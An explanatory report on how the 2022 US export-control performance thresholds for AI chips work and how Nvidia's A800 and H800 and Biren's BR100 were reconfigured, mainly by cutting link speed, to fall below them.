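# How US export-control performance thresholds shaped Chinese GPU designs

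## Why a US rule decides what a Taiwanese foundry may make for Chinese designers

Since October 2022, US export controls have required suppliers to hold a US government licence before sending the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. A chip whose performance reaches a stated threshold needs a licence, and a chip just below it usually does not. The controls first affected Nvidia and AMD, the American companies that led the market, but the same thresholds apply to chips that Chinese companies design themselves and order from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker. Chinese designers who wanted TSMC to make their chip therefore had a reason to keep its performance below the thresholds.

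### What an AI chip does

The graphics processing unit (GPU) was first made to draw images, which requires repeating the same simple calculation for millions of points. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI, require similar work because they multiply large tables of numbers and add up the results. An AI GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that do this in parallel. Some designers leave out the graphics functions and call the product an accelerator, but the industry loosely calls both GPUs.

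A chip's computing power is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second, usually given in trillions (TOPS). The figure means little without the bit length of the numbers. Short numbers need less circuitry than long ones, so a typical AI chip does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can fetch data from its memory, and it can matter more than computing power. A language model with 7 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, fills 14 gigabytes. To produce one more fragment of text for a single user, the chip must read all 14 gigabytes and do roughly 14 billion operations. At 280 TOPS, the arithmetic takes 0.05 milliseconds. Reading the data from a memory that delivers 1,400 gigabytes per second (GB/s) takes 10 milliseconds, two hundred times as long, so doubling the computing power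 would not help this user. Computing power matters more when the chip serves many users together, because one pass through the memory then serves all of them. To get more bandwidth, AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory placed right beside the processor.

Links between chips matter because large models do not fit on one GPU. Training one can take thousands of GPUs, each with a share of the data or the model, and they exchange intermediate results at every step. If the links are slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. Nvidia's link is called NVLink, and the Shanghai designer Biren's is called BLink. Designers quote the speed of both in gigabytes per second (GB/s).

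### Dies, packages and foundries

A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon and saws the disc into pieces called dies. The foundry or a packaging firm then mounts one or more dies, sometimes with stacks of HBM, on a base with electrical connections. The finished part is called a package. Lithography machines cannot print a die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so a designer who wants more silicon joins two or more dies inside one package with a die-to-die link. Links between finished packages are called chip-to-chip links.

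CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a chip's performance can change between the foundry and the packaging plant. Each die in a multi-die package has less computing power than the whole package, while a single die may have more than the part sold, because manufacturers often switch off some of its circuits during testing and packaging. US rules apply the thresholds to the assembled product, up to a circuit board with several packages on it, so a designer cannot avoid them by dividing one powerful chip into weaker dies.

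Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing processes by a length in nanometres (nm), though this length no longer matches the size of any particular feature. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area and less energy per operation. Most leading AI chips use 7 nm processes or smaller, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC began making 7 nm chips in volume in 2018, and Nvidia used that generation for the A100, its leading AI chip of 2020. A new Chinese designer could therefore buy the same class of manufacturing as Nvidia without building a factory.

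Chinese designers had no comparable supplier at home. SMIC, the largest foundry in mainland China, was only beginning to make chips of that class in 2022, and the October 2022 rule made this harder by restricting US tools for any Chinese factory that makes logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below. At the same time, Washington limited the performance of the chips that Taiwanese foundries could make for Chinese designers. Chinese designers still used Taiwanese foundries for years. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until November 2026, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements.

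Five designers recur in what follows.

- Biren, founded in Shanghai in 2019, designed the BR100, whose link speed it is reported to have cut after the rule appeared.
- T-Head is the chip-design arm of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, and works largely for Alibaba's own data centres.
- MetaX is a Shanghai GPU company that former AMD engineers founded in 2020.
- Enflame, also in Shanghai, designs AI accelerators for data centres and has the internet company Tencent as a shareholder and customer.
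- Moore Threads, in Beijing, has a former head of Nvidia's China business as its founder and sells graphics cards as well as AI chips.

Biren, MetaX and Moore Threads are all "fabless", meaning they design chips and pay others to make them (Yicai Global, *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*, 2026). Biren now says it has replaced its foreign components and services with domestic or in-house ones, and Enflame says it is developing chips using a domestic supply chain.

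### What the October 2022 controls were for

The US Department of Commerce writes and administers export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security. In the preamble to the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said the rule was meant to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence work and surveillance. It argued that China was already using such systems to speed up military planning and logistics, improve calculations in weapons design, and monitor its citizens.

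In a briefing to companies a few days later, Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary responsible for export administration, described a broader ambition. She said that for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the United States would no longer settle for a relative advantage and would seek "as large of a lead as possible" (Kendler, 2022, *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security’s (BIS) rule*). She also said that the bureau had drawn the measures narrowly, to cover only the most advanced chips and disrupt commerce as little as possible. These aims are in tension, because a lower performance threshold would extend the US lead but disrupt more commerce.

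China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, helps explain why the rule uses performance numbers when the worry is military use. In justifying its restrictions on Americans who assist Chinese chip factories, the bureau argued that the policy makes it harder to tell which items are for a prohibited use. If a buyer's declared purpose is poor evidence, the obvious alternative is to regulate the product's properties. When someone at the briefing asked how the rule defined artificial intelligence, Kendler said that it did not and that the controls rest on the chip's technical parameters.

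### From the control list to a refused licence

The bureau's Export Administration Regulations include the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology. The October 2022 rule added two entries to it, 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers and assemblies that contain them. The thresholds in 3A090 originally covered computing power and link speed together. The October 2023 version covered computing power and computing power per unit of die area.

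An item can fall under the regulations without needing a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) had clarified earlier that year that whether an item needs one depends on its classification, destination, end user and end use. For 3A090 chips, the October 2022 rule requires a licence for exports from the United States to China, shipments to China from any other country, and transfers within China.

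The bureau reviews most of these applications under a "presumption of denial", which means that officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. Kendler said that they would weigh an item's non-commercial uses, the risk of diversion to the military, and whether China could get it elsewhere. Facilities in China belonging to American or allied companies could expect case-by-case review, but Chinese chip designers could not, so in practice the threshold worked more like a prohibition than a paperwork requirement.

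A relaxation in January 2026 did little to change this for Chinese designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips to case-by-case review if they were already on sale in the United States. The change covers only exports from the United States, and Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments of the same chips from abroad to China remain under the presumption of denial. A Chinese company therefore could not expect a licence to ship a chip of its own design, with performance similar to the H200's, from Taiwan to China.

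### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under US law

An AI chip designed in Shanghai, made by TSMC in Taiwan and sold to a data centre in Hangzhou can fall under US export controls without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends those controls to foreign goods made with US technology, software or equipment. Earlier versions of the rule served other purposes, and in October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added one for advanced computing. It covers a chip only if the chip meets both a product test and a destination test.

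1. *Where the chip comes from.* The chip meets this half of the product test if it is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software. It also does so if it comes from a factory in which a "major component" is itself the direct product of such technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A single essential tool is enough, and the tool need not have been built in the United States. TSMC's factories depend on US equipment throughout.
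2. *What the chip can do.* The other half of the product test is performance. The chip must fall under 3A090, or meet its performance parameters while classified under another entry.
3. *Where the chip is going.* In the 2022 text, the destination test was met if there was "knowledge" that the chip was bound for China or would go into a product bound for China. CSET explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is likely, and that what one employee knows counts as known to the firm.

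If every answer is yes, the chip is subject to US regulations. TSMC then needs a licence to send it to China, and its application faces a presumption of denial.

The designer has a choice at the second step. Shanghai companies could hardly persuade TSMC to remove US equipment from its factories, and they wanted to sell in China, but they could change the chip. If the chip's performance was below the threshold, the advanced computing rule did not apply, and TSMC could fill the order without a licence under that rule.

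The rule also covers the design itself, so shipping the chip somewhere other than China does not necessarily avoid the rule. To order a chip, a designer sends the foundry a file that describes every layer of the circuit. A designer headquartered in China needs a US licence to send that file out of the country if it used US design software and the chip meets the threshold, even if the chip will never be shipped to China. American companies dominate the market for this software. The bureau justified the requirement by citing past cases in which chips designed by Chinese entities had been diverted to China's military. A foundry that works from a file exported without the required licence can also be in breach, so TSMC has its own reason to question a customer.

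The October 2023 revision expanded the rule's destinations from China to more than forty countries. The text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, as of April 2026, covers chips destined for anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule of 19 November 2026 kept this worldwide scope.

The November rule also left designers with much less choice. Foundries already had to presume that an advanced chip was above the threshold until shown otherwise, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gave designers in restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC had halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a licence, so designing a chip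 to stay below the threshold is no longer enough for these customers. They can generally still order at 28 and 40 nm, without HBM or advanced packaging.

### Control by name: the Entity List

A separate control depends on who the customer is. The Entity List names organisations that the US government has reasonable cause to believe are involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee of several government departments adds a name by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed organisation the items specified in its entry, which for many Chinese entries means every item subject to US export regulations.

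Putting a Chinese company on the US Entity List did not necessarily stop TSMC from serving it, because a chip made in Taiwan might not be subject to US regulations. The October 2022 rule addressed this gap for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including the chip designers Phytium and Hygon and the National University of Defense Technology. It added a "footnote 4" to their entries, which applies a separate foreign direct product rule to them. This rule has the same kind of test for US technology and equipment but no performance test. A chip that meets the technology and equipment test therefore needs a licence, however slow it is, if a footnote 4 organisation is the buyer or if the chip will go into something that organisation makes or orders.

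An unlisted company therefore had an incentive to make its chip less capable, since this could bring the chip within the rules. That option was not open to a footnote 4 company. Biren and Moore Threads were unlisted until October 2023, when the bureau added both to the Entity List with that footnote.

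## The October 2022 threshold: link speed and computing power together

The original entry 3A090 set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more, and the bit length of its operations multiplied by its TOPS had to come to 4800 or more. If L is the link speed in GB/s, b the bit length and T the TOPS at that bit length, a supplier needed a licence when

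L ≥ 600 **and** b × T ≥ 4800.

Both thresholds were inclusive, so a chip at exactly 600 and exactly 4800 needed a licence. The entry took effect on 21 October 2022, two weeks after the Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule.

Washington first restricted named products. At the bureau's October briefing, a questioner mentioned letters that Nvidia and AMD had received some weeks earlier, which the companies had said affected Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI250 and MI250X. Kendler would not comment on individual letters but said that the October rule now applied. The change mattered to Chinese designers because a letter to Nvidia did not bind TSMC, whereas the threshold covered any company's chips.

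### What counted towards 600 GB/s

A chip met the link-speed condition if its "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" was 600 GB/s or more, or if it was "programmable to have" such a rate. The rate included traffic with other integrated circuits, except "volatile memories". Several of these phrases limited how a designer could bring a chip below the threshold.

A "bidirectional" rate counts traffic in both directions. The A100 has twelve NVLink connections, each carrying up to 25 GB/s out and 25 GB/s in at the same time, for a total of 600 GB/s. A company that counted only one direction would report 300 GB/s for the same hardware.

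"All inputs and outputs" covers more than the link a company advertises. The A100 also has a PCI Express port, the standard connection between a chip and the rest of its server, which adds 64 GB/s and brings the total to 664. If Nvidia had switched off one of the twelve NVLink connections, the chip would still have had 614 GB/s. Switching off a second would have lowered the total to 564, below the threshold.

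The exception for volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, covered HBM. This excluded a lot of bandwidth, since the 80-gigabyte A100 reads its HBM at about 2,000 GB/s. Without the exception, many ordinary graphics cards would have met the link-speed condition through their memory alone. Because memory bandwidth did not count in the 2022 test, designers could give a chip as much of it as memory makers could supply.

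The link-speed condition also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher speed. A chip therefore still met the condition if its manufacturer slowed the link with a software setting that the customer could reverse. Only a reduction that the customer could not undo would keep the chip from meeting it.

"Integrated circuit" was the least clear of these terms for a designer who joined several dies. The control list includes multichip integrated circuits, so a whole package can be a single circuit, and the entry added up the computing power of all the processing units in a circuit. On that reading, traffic between two dies in one package is internal and does not count towards 600 GB/s, though the entry did not say so. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that 3A090 goes by the performance of a single chip, while an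 older entry for computers adds up performance across many. A server therefore did not become restricted merely by holding many chips that each fell below the threshold.

### The A100 at the boundary

The second condition had four branches. The first covered processors that carry out programmed instructions, as a GPU does. The second covered digital computing units that do not work from instructions, and the third covered analogue units, whose TOPS the exporter multiplied by 8. The fourth added the other results together, so a designer could not avoid meeting the condition by dividing the work among different types of circuit.

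Multiplying by bit length offsets the higher operation counts that chips reach on shorter numbers. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 624 trillion 8-bit ones. Both give the same result:

312 × 16 = 4,992 and 624 × 8 = 4,992.

Where the results differed, the exporter had to use the highest. Nvidia therefore could not use the result for the A100's most accurate arithmetic, on 64-bit numbers, which reaches only 19.5 trillion operations per second and a product of 1,248.

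Nvidia's documents also give the A100 a figure of 624 for 16-bit numbers, twice the one above. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that since 2020 Nvidia's matrix circuits have been able to speed up "sparse" calculations, in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. The 624 figure assumes this speed-up. The rule counted only "dense" operations, which lack that pattern, so the right figure for the A100 is 312.

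The A100's score of 4,992 was 4 percent above the computing threshold, and its NVLink connections alone put it exactly on the link-speed threshold. The graphics-industry analyst Jon Peddie describes the limits as roughly equivalent to an A100 (Peddie, in *China's Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions*). The bureau did not say that it based the numbers on this chip, but such a close match on both measures is unlikely to be a coincidence. Kendler had described the controlled chips as the most advanced "that exist today", though the A100 was by then two years old. The thresholds left no margin below the A100, the weakest chip the bureau wanted to control.

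### What is an operation?

Companies that tried to apply the formula could not always tell what to count. In comments on the rule, one objected that TOPS depends on the word "operations", which the rule did not define and the industry uses inconsistently, and another asked for a formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the calculation was ambiguous.

One of several sources of the trouble in the October 2022 rule was its definition of bit length as the highest bit length of any input or output of the operation. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe Nvidia's first matrix circuits as multiplying two tables of 16-bit numbers and adding a third table, where the third table and the result can each hold either 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Designers often choose 32 bits for the sum because small rounding errors accumulate. Read literally, the rule then gave the operation a bit length of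 32, and the A100 came to 9,984 instead of 4,992. In the rule's own example, however, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits just reached the threshold. The A100 was above the threshold on either reading, but a chip with 200 trillion such operations per second would have been below it on one reading, at 3,200, and above it on the other, at 6,400.

Another problem was that the rule could count more operations for the same calculation on some computing units than on a GPU. For units that do not work from instructions, it counted 2N − 1 operations for each result based on N inputs. Multiplying four inputs by four weights and adding the products takes four multiplications and three additions, or seven operations, which is what the formula gives when N is 4. But the rule also counted each adjustable weight stored in the unit as an input, which made N equal to 8 and the total 15. On a GPU,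 the rule counted each multiplication and addition separately, so the total was seven.

Whether a chip reached the computing threshold also depended on its clock speed. A chip's TOPS is the number of arithmetic operations it does per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. For the A100, this is 432 matrix circuits × 256 multiply-add pairs × 2 operations per pair × 1.41 billion cycles per second, or 312 trillion operations per second. At 1.35 billion cycles per second, the same chip would do 299 trillion, and its TOPS multiplied by bit length would be about 4,780, just below the threshold. Peddie considers this a major flaw in the regulation, because a manufacturer can easily change the clock speed. The rule did require exporters to use the highest rate theoretically possible, but it also required them to use the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure,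 and these two figures can differ.

The list of countable operations was also broad. It included "bit-manipulation" and "bitwise" operations, which change or compare individual binary digits, and one commenter asked whether this covered any kind of data processing. If it did, the chip in a network switch might qualify, since it is built to move data quickly. The bureau replied that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment. Makers of programmable logic chips had the opposite problem. One commenter pointed out that these chips, whose circuits the customer configures after purchase, have no inherent computing or communication capability until they are configured.

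A commenter also asked the bureau to define the aggregate transfer rate, the measure of link speed, and explain how to calculate it. In October 2023, the bureau replied that it was keeping the measure, but the revised entry in the same document no longer contained it. For computing power, the bureau considered publishing a practical guide but decided with its technical advisers to replace the formula.

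Under the two-part test, a designer who was unsure how to count a chip's operations could rely on its link speed instead. A chip clearly below 600 GB/s did not need a licence under 3A090, however its TOPS were counted, and adding up the speeds of a few connections was far easier than deciding what counted as an operation.

### How Nvidia passed the test with faster chips

Nvidia began selling the A800 in China in November 2022, a month after the rule. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* (2023), it differed from the A100 only in its chip-to-chip link, which Nvidia had cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. Adding PCI Express brings the total to 464 GB/s, well below the threshold. The computing power figure remained at 4,992. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* said the chip met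 the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", which closely matches the rule's "programmable to have" wording.

The H800 followed in March 2023. It was a version of the H100, which has about three times the A100's computing power. Nvidia declined to disclose the differences, so the evidence here is weaker. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had cut the link speed by about half, and gives the resulting speed as around 300 GB/s. That figure looks like half of the A100's 600 GB/s, whereas half of the H100's 900 GB/s NVLink speed is 450 GB/s. Adding 128 GB/s for the H100's newer PCI Express port gives 578 GB/s, so a cut of about half would have been just enough to get below the threshold. A specification sheet seen by Reuters showed the H800 matching the H100's computing power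 at some settings used in AI work (Reuters' *Exclusive-US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China*).

The table applies the October 2022 test to these chips and to the RTX 4090, a gaming card Nvidia released that month. The computing figures are for dense operations.

| Chip | Bit length × TOPS | NVLink speed | Licence needed under 3A090 in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
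| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | about half the H100's | No |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,300 | none | No |

A rule that joins two conditions with "and" doesn't cover a chip that fails one of them, however far it exceeds the other. A chip with a link speed of 599 GB/s could have had ten times the A100's computing power and still not have needed a licence under 3A090. The H800 had about three times as much, so Nvidia could sell China a far more powerful processor than the A100, which it had lost permission to sell six months earlier.

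If the bureau had written "or", a designer would have had to bring both numbers down. The bureau did use "or" in the same rule for a lower category, 3A991.p, which covered chips with at least 8 TOPS or an aggregate transfer rate of at least 150 GB/s. The A800 was well above both limits and so fell into this category, but its licence requirement was aimed at countries such as Iran, Syria and North Korea.

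### Why link speed was the cheaper loss

Nvidia could have kept the A100 outside the controls by reducing either its link speed or its computing power. A 4 percent cut in computing power would have been enough, but Nvidia gave up a third of the NVLink speed instead. The A100's successor, the H100, helps explain this choice. To bring the H100 below the computing threshold of 4800, Nvidia would have had to remove about 70 percent of its computing power, leaving a new chip no better than one from 2020. By cutting the link speed by about half, it could keep all of the computing power. Each later, faster generation would have needed an even larger cut in computing power to stay below the threshold.

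Reducing link speed also affects less of a customer's work than reducing computing power. Every AI calculation uses the arithmetic units, but the link matters only when a job is spread over several chips. The language model with 7 billion parameters described earlier takes up 14 gigabytes, so it fits in the memory of one A800 and runs as fast as on an A100 because it doesn't use the link. A slower link can lengthen the training of a large model across thousands of chips.

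Nvidia probably did not need a new die either, since the link is made of a dozen identical connections, which are easy to switch off in a finished die. The A800's quick release supports this, since designing and making a new die takes far longer than a month.

Chinese customers bought the modified chips. Nvidia confirmed to Data Center Dynamics that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* puts shipments of the A800 and H800 to China at hundreds of thousands and calls their performance in actual AI applications nearly identical to that of the originals. That description is unlikely to hold for every way of dividing work among chips. The sales are better evidence that the chips were useful, but buyers had no legal source of the originals, so their orders show only that the A800 and H800 were better than the alternatives.

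### Why the bureau included link speed

The October 2022 rule does not explain why link speed was part of the test. Kendler's briefing does not explain it either, and describes the controlled chips only as very powerful and "also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips". Officials explained why they dropped the condition in October 2023, but not why they had adopted it.

*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published soon after the rule by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest explanation of the condition. It describes the condition as a way to single out chips that customers connect in data centres and supercomputers to train and run large models. China could still buy powerful parallel processors for individual machines, such as video game consoles.

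The RTX 4090 fits this reading. It does about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which multiplied by the bit length gives about 5,300, more than the A100's score. A test of computing power alone would have covered it. But the card has no NVLink, and its PCI Express port carries only about a tenth of the 600 GB/s threshold. After the bureau dropped the link-speed condition, Nvidia listed the RTX 4090 with the A800 and H800 among the products covered by the new rule, in a filing quoted in Wccftech's *US Government Restricts Exports of NVIDIA’s China-Exclusive H800 & A800 AI GPUs*. The bureau also had to write a separate exemption for less powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres. In 2022 the link-speed condition had excluded such chips whatever their intended use.

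What is known about the drafting also supports this interpretation. The bureau began work on the rule in spring 2022, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. It discussed how to set technical specifications with experts in federal agencies and companies, and consulted a committee of industry and government representatives about minimising disruption to the market. A second condition that exempted millions of gaming cards would have helped limit that disruption, although GAO does not mention link speed.

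Link speed was a weak way to identify a data-centre chip. Game consoles and gaming cards have slow links because their buyers do not need fast ones, but a company can also put a slower link on a chip meant for data centres. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that some chips outside the original control could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it.

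## Biren's BR100 and the cut from 640 to 576 GB/s

Biren's BR100 exceeded both limits in the October 2022 rule. The company appears to have responded as Nvidia did with the A800, by keeping the chip's computing power and reducing its link speed. The evidence is much more limited than for Nvidia, consisting of a changed specification, a few press reports citing unnamed sources, and an order that TSMC reportedly suspended.

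### The chip Biren presented in August 2022

*壁仞 BR100 GPGPU* (Hong and Xu, 2022) presented Biren's chip at Hot Chips, an annual conference where companies describe new processors. TSMC made the chip on a 7 nm process. It has 77 billion transistors on 1,074 square millimetres of silicon, an area too large for a lithography machine to print as one die, so Biren divided it into two dies of 537 square millimetres each, joined by an 896 GB/s link. The package also holds 64 gigabytes of HBM in four stacks. Biren could also sell a single die in a smaller package, as the BR104, without paying for a second design.

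Hong and Xu gave peak speeds for four number formats. Multiplying each by its bit length gives the score that the October rule used:

- 8-bit: 2,048 TOPS × 8 = 16,384
- 16-bit: 1,024 TOPS × 16 = 16,384
- 24-bit, in a format of Biren's own: 512 TOPS × 24 = 12,288
- 32-bit: 256 TOPS × 32 = 8,192

All four scores are above the threshold of 4800, and the highest is 3.4 times the threshold. That is slightly higher than the H100's score of about 15,800, though the H100 is made on a newer process. The BR100 has no 64-bit arithmetic, which rules it out for some scientific computing but did not affect its score.

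Hong and Xu also presented Biren's own measurements, in which the BR100 ran five neural networks at 2.4 to 2.8 times the speed of an A100. The gain is smaller than the 3.3-fold difference in peak computing power. Memory may be one reason, since the BR100's HBM delivers 1.64 terabytes per second, less than the 80-gigabyte A100's memory does.

The link speed is harder to find in the slides. Hong and Xu list eight BLinks and an "external I/O bandwidth" of 2.3 terabytes per second, which would be almost four times the threshold if all of it counted. That figure probably includes the HBM, since 1.64 terabytes per second of memory traffic plus 0.64 of other traffic is 2.28. The October rule excluded volatile memory, so only the 0.64 terabytes per second counts toward the threshold.

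That remainder has two parts. Each BLink carries 64 GB/s, counting both directions, according to Chips and Cheese's *Hot Chips 34* (2022), so eight carry 512 GB/s. The PCI Express port adds 128 GB/s. Some accounts call this the CXL link, after a protocol that runs over the same wires and keeps the data held by the GPU and the server's main processor consistent. The total is

8 × 64 + 128 = 640 GB/s,

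or 40 GB/s above the threshold.

### Seven links instead of eight

After the rule appeared, Biren changed the specification on its website, according to SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*. The BR100 now had seven BLinks, which gives

7 × 64 + 128 = 576 GB/s,

Biren cut the BR100's bandwidth from 640 to 576 GB/s, 4 percent below the 600 GB/s threshold, by giving up one BLink, the smallest whole link it could remove. Running the PCI Express port at the previous generation's speed would also have removed 64 GB/s, but software can usually set such a port to either speed, so the chip would still have been "programmable to have" the higher rate.

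The cut removed 10 percent of the link speed. To get below the computing threshold instead, Biren would have had to remove about 71 percent of the computing power. The BR100 has 32 clusters of arithmetic units, each contributing 512 points to the total of 16,384. Biren would have had to switch off 23 of them, leaving nine with a total of 4,608, because a tenth would have raised the total to 5,120, above the threshold. It could also have kept all 32 and slowed the clock from 1 gigahertz to less than 0.3. Biren had advertised the BR100 as beating the A100, but either change would have made it slightly less powerful than that chip.

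Losing the eighth link may have made very little difference to customers. Biren designed its servers to hold eight BR100s, with each GPU linked directly to the other seven, which takes seven BLinks per GPU. Any two GPUs in the server could still exchange data directly at 64 GB/s. The design that Biren showed at Hot Chips sent data between servers through ordinary network cards.

Before the rule, a Biren employee told SemiAnalysis that the company planned to use all eight links for traffic both within and between servers, so removing the eighth might have deprived large clusters of a faster route between servers. Nvidia made a much larger cut on the A800, reducing NVLink speed by a third, and still found buyers.

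The BR104 needed no such change because its link speed was already far below 600 GB/s. It has half the BR100's computing power, so its score is 1,024 × 8 = 8,192, or 1.7 times the threshold. SemiAnalysis puts its link speed at 384 GB/s, with 256 from BLink and 128 from PCI Express, which is the maximum for a single die using four BLinks. Mujtaba's *Birentech Details China’s Most Powerful GPU, The Biren BR100* reproduces Biren's product tables, which list only three BLinks for the BR104 card on sale, giving a total of 320 GB/s.

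| | Bit length × TOPS | BLink | PCI Express | Total link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR100, August 2022 | 16,384 | 512 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 640 GB/s |
| BR100, revised specification | 16,384 | 448 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 576 GB/s |
| BR104 card | 8,192 | 192 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 320 GB/s |

If these are the right totals, Biren could have kept ordering both chips from TSMC. The revised BR100 would have had 3.3 times the A100's computing score and 87 percent of its total link speed.

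### What the press reported, and on whose word

Bloomberg published the first account of the matter on 21 October 2022, the day the new entry took effect. People with direct knowledge said Biren believed the controls did not cover its chips, and one of them said TSMC and Biren had reached that conclusion after reviewing the designs together. Both companies declined to comment, and the US Commerce Department would not discuss individual companies.

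Bloomberg also cited analysts at the brokerage Bernstein, led by Mark Li, who had compared various chips with the rule and found Biren's "fortunately just below the threshold". This is weaker support than it looks, because the analysts were calculating from a specification and had no evidence about the chip itself. The August figures give 640 GB/s. The analysts may have used the revised specification, since 576 GB/s fits their description well, or they may have left the PCI Express port out of the August figures, which gives 512 GB/s.

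A few days later, *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (Bloomberg, 2022) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that TSMC had suspended production for Biren. The person said TSMC had not decided whether the chips met the threshold but was stopping supply for the time being. The two accounts conflict on whether TSMC had reached a conclusion. The second article attributed the earlier finding to Biren alone, so the first source may have been passing on Biren's view of a review that TSMC had not finished.

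The source's reason for the suspension is legally odd. TSMC was reacting to public information that Biren's products outperformed the A100, but a chip could be much faster than the A100 and still not need a licence, as the A800's successor, the H800, showed a few months later. Biren had supplied much of the performance information itself. Peddie points out that on 9 September, less than two weeks after Washington had told Nvidia to stop selling the A100 to China, Biren announced that its BR104 had beaten the A100 in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Peddie calls the timing a poor move. Biren had just advertised its slower chip as better than a banned one, so it was badly placed to persuade TSMC that its faster chip was exempt.

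TSMC also had little to lose by stopping supply to Biren. Bernstein estimated that the new controls as a whole would reduce TSMC's 2023 sales by 0.4 percent, and Biren was only one of the customers affected. If TSMC had supplied a chip that US officials later judged to be above the threshold, it would have broken US law.

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, dismissed the first Bloomberg report as false and criticised both reports for relying on one person. Its own evidence was a comparison of Biren's old and new specifications and the earlier conversation with the Biren employee. Peddie also reports the change, but parts of his account match SemiAnalysis's almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation.

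SemiAnalysis accuses Biren of trying to evade sanctions. Whether that is fair depends on whether the revised chip was really below the threshold, which is disputed. If it was, Biren designed a chip to fall outside the rule, as Nvidia did with the A800, and did not break it.

In November the Financial Times reported that Biren and Alibaba were redesigning chips to avoid the controls. TechNode, which summarised the story, attributes it to six people. A source said Biren had started its redesign and hoped TSMC could produce the chips. The newspaper also reported that the BR100's transfer rate had changed from 640 to 576 GB/s. An unnamed senior engineer at Biren told the newspaper that there were "several ways" to calculate the rate.

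### Alibaba's T-Head

The same report is the main evidence that the October rule affected Alibaba's designs. A source familiar with T-Head said the team was studying how to alter a new 5 nm AI chip. The work could take months and cost more than $10 million.

Unlike Biren, T-Head was reportedly still considering a change. The source did not identify the chip or give its computing power or link speed, so it is impossible to tell how far it was above the threshold or which of the two figures T-Head meant to reduce. The cost and delay suggest a change to the die itself, which would require a new set of masks, the templates a foundry uses to print a circuit. These are very expensive at 5 nm, and switching off a link in finished dies would have been much cheaper.

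A T-Head spokesperson replied that its core products were solely for Alibaba's own use and complied with all relevant regulations, but did not deny that a redesign was under way. Keeping the chips for its own use would not have helped Alibaba, because 3A090 applied to any chip bound for China that met the threshold, whether the buyer meant to sell it or use it. The claim of compliance is consistent with a redesign, since T-Head could comply by making a chip less capable.

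### Several ways to calculate one number

Biren's engineer was right that the rate could come out differently. The same BR100 could be well below the threshold or well above it:

| What counts | Link speed | Against 600 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Eight BLinks and PCI Express, one direction only | 320 GB/s | Below |
| Eight BLinks, without PCI Express | 512 GB/s | Below |
| Seven BLinks and PCI Express | 576 GB/s | Below |
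| Eight BLinks and PCI Express | 640 GB/s | Above |
| One die by itself, with its link to the other die | at least 896 GB/s | Above |

The wording of the entry rules out the two lowest figures. It specified a "bidirectional" rate over "all inputs and outputs", so Biren could not count only one direction or leave out the PCI Express port. Biren seems to have accepted this, because it changed the number of BLinks, which it would not have needed to do if the chip's rate counted as 512 GB/s.

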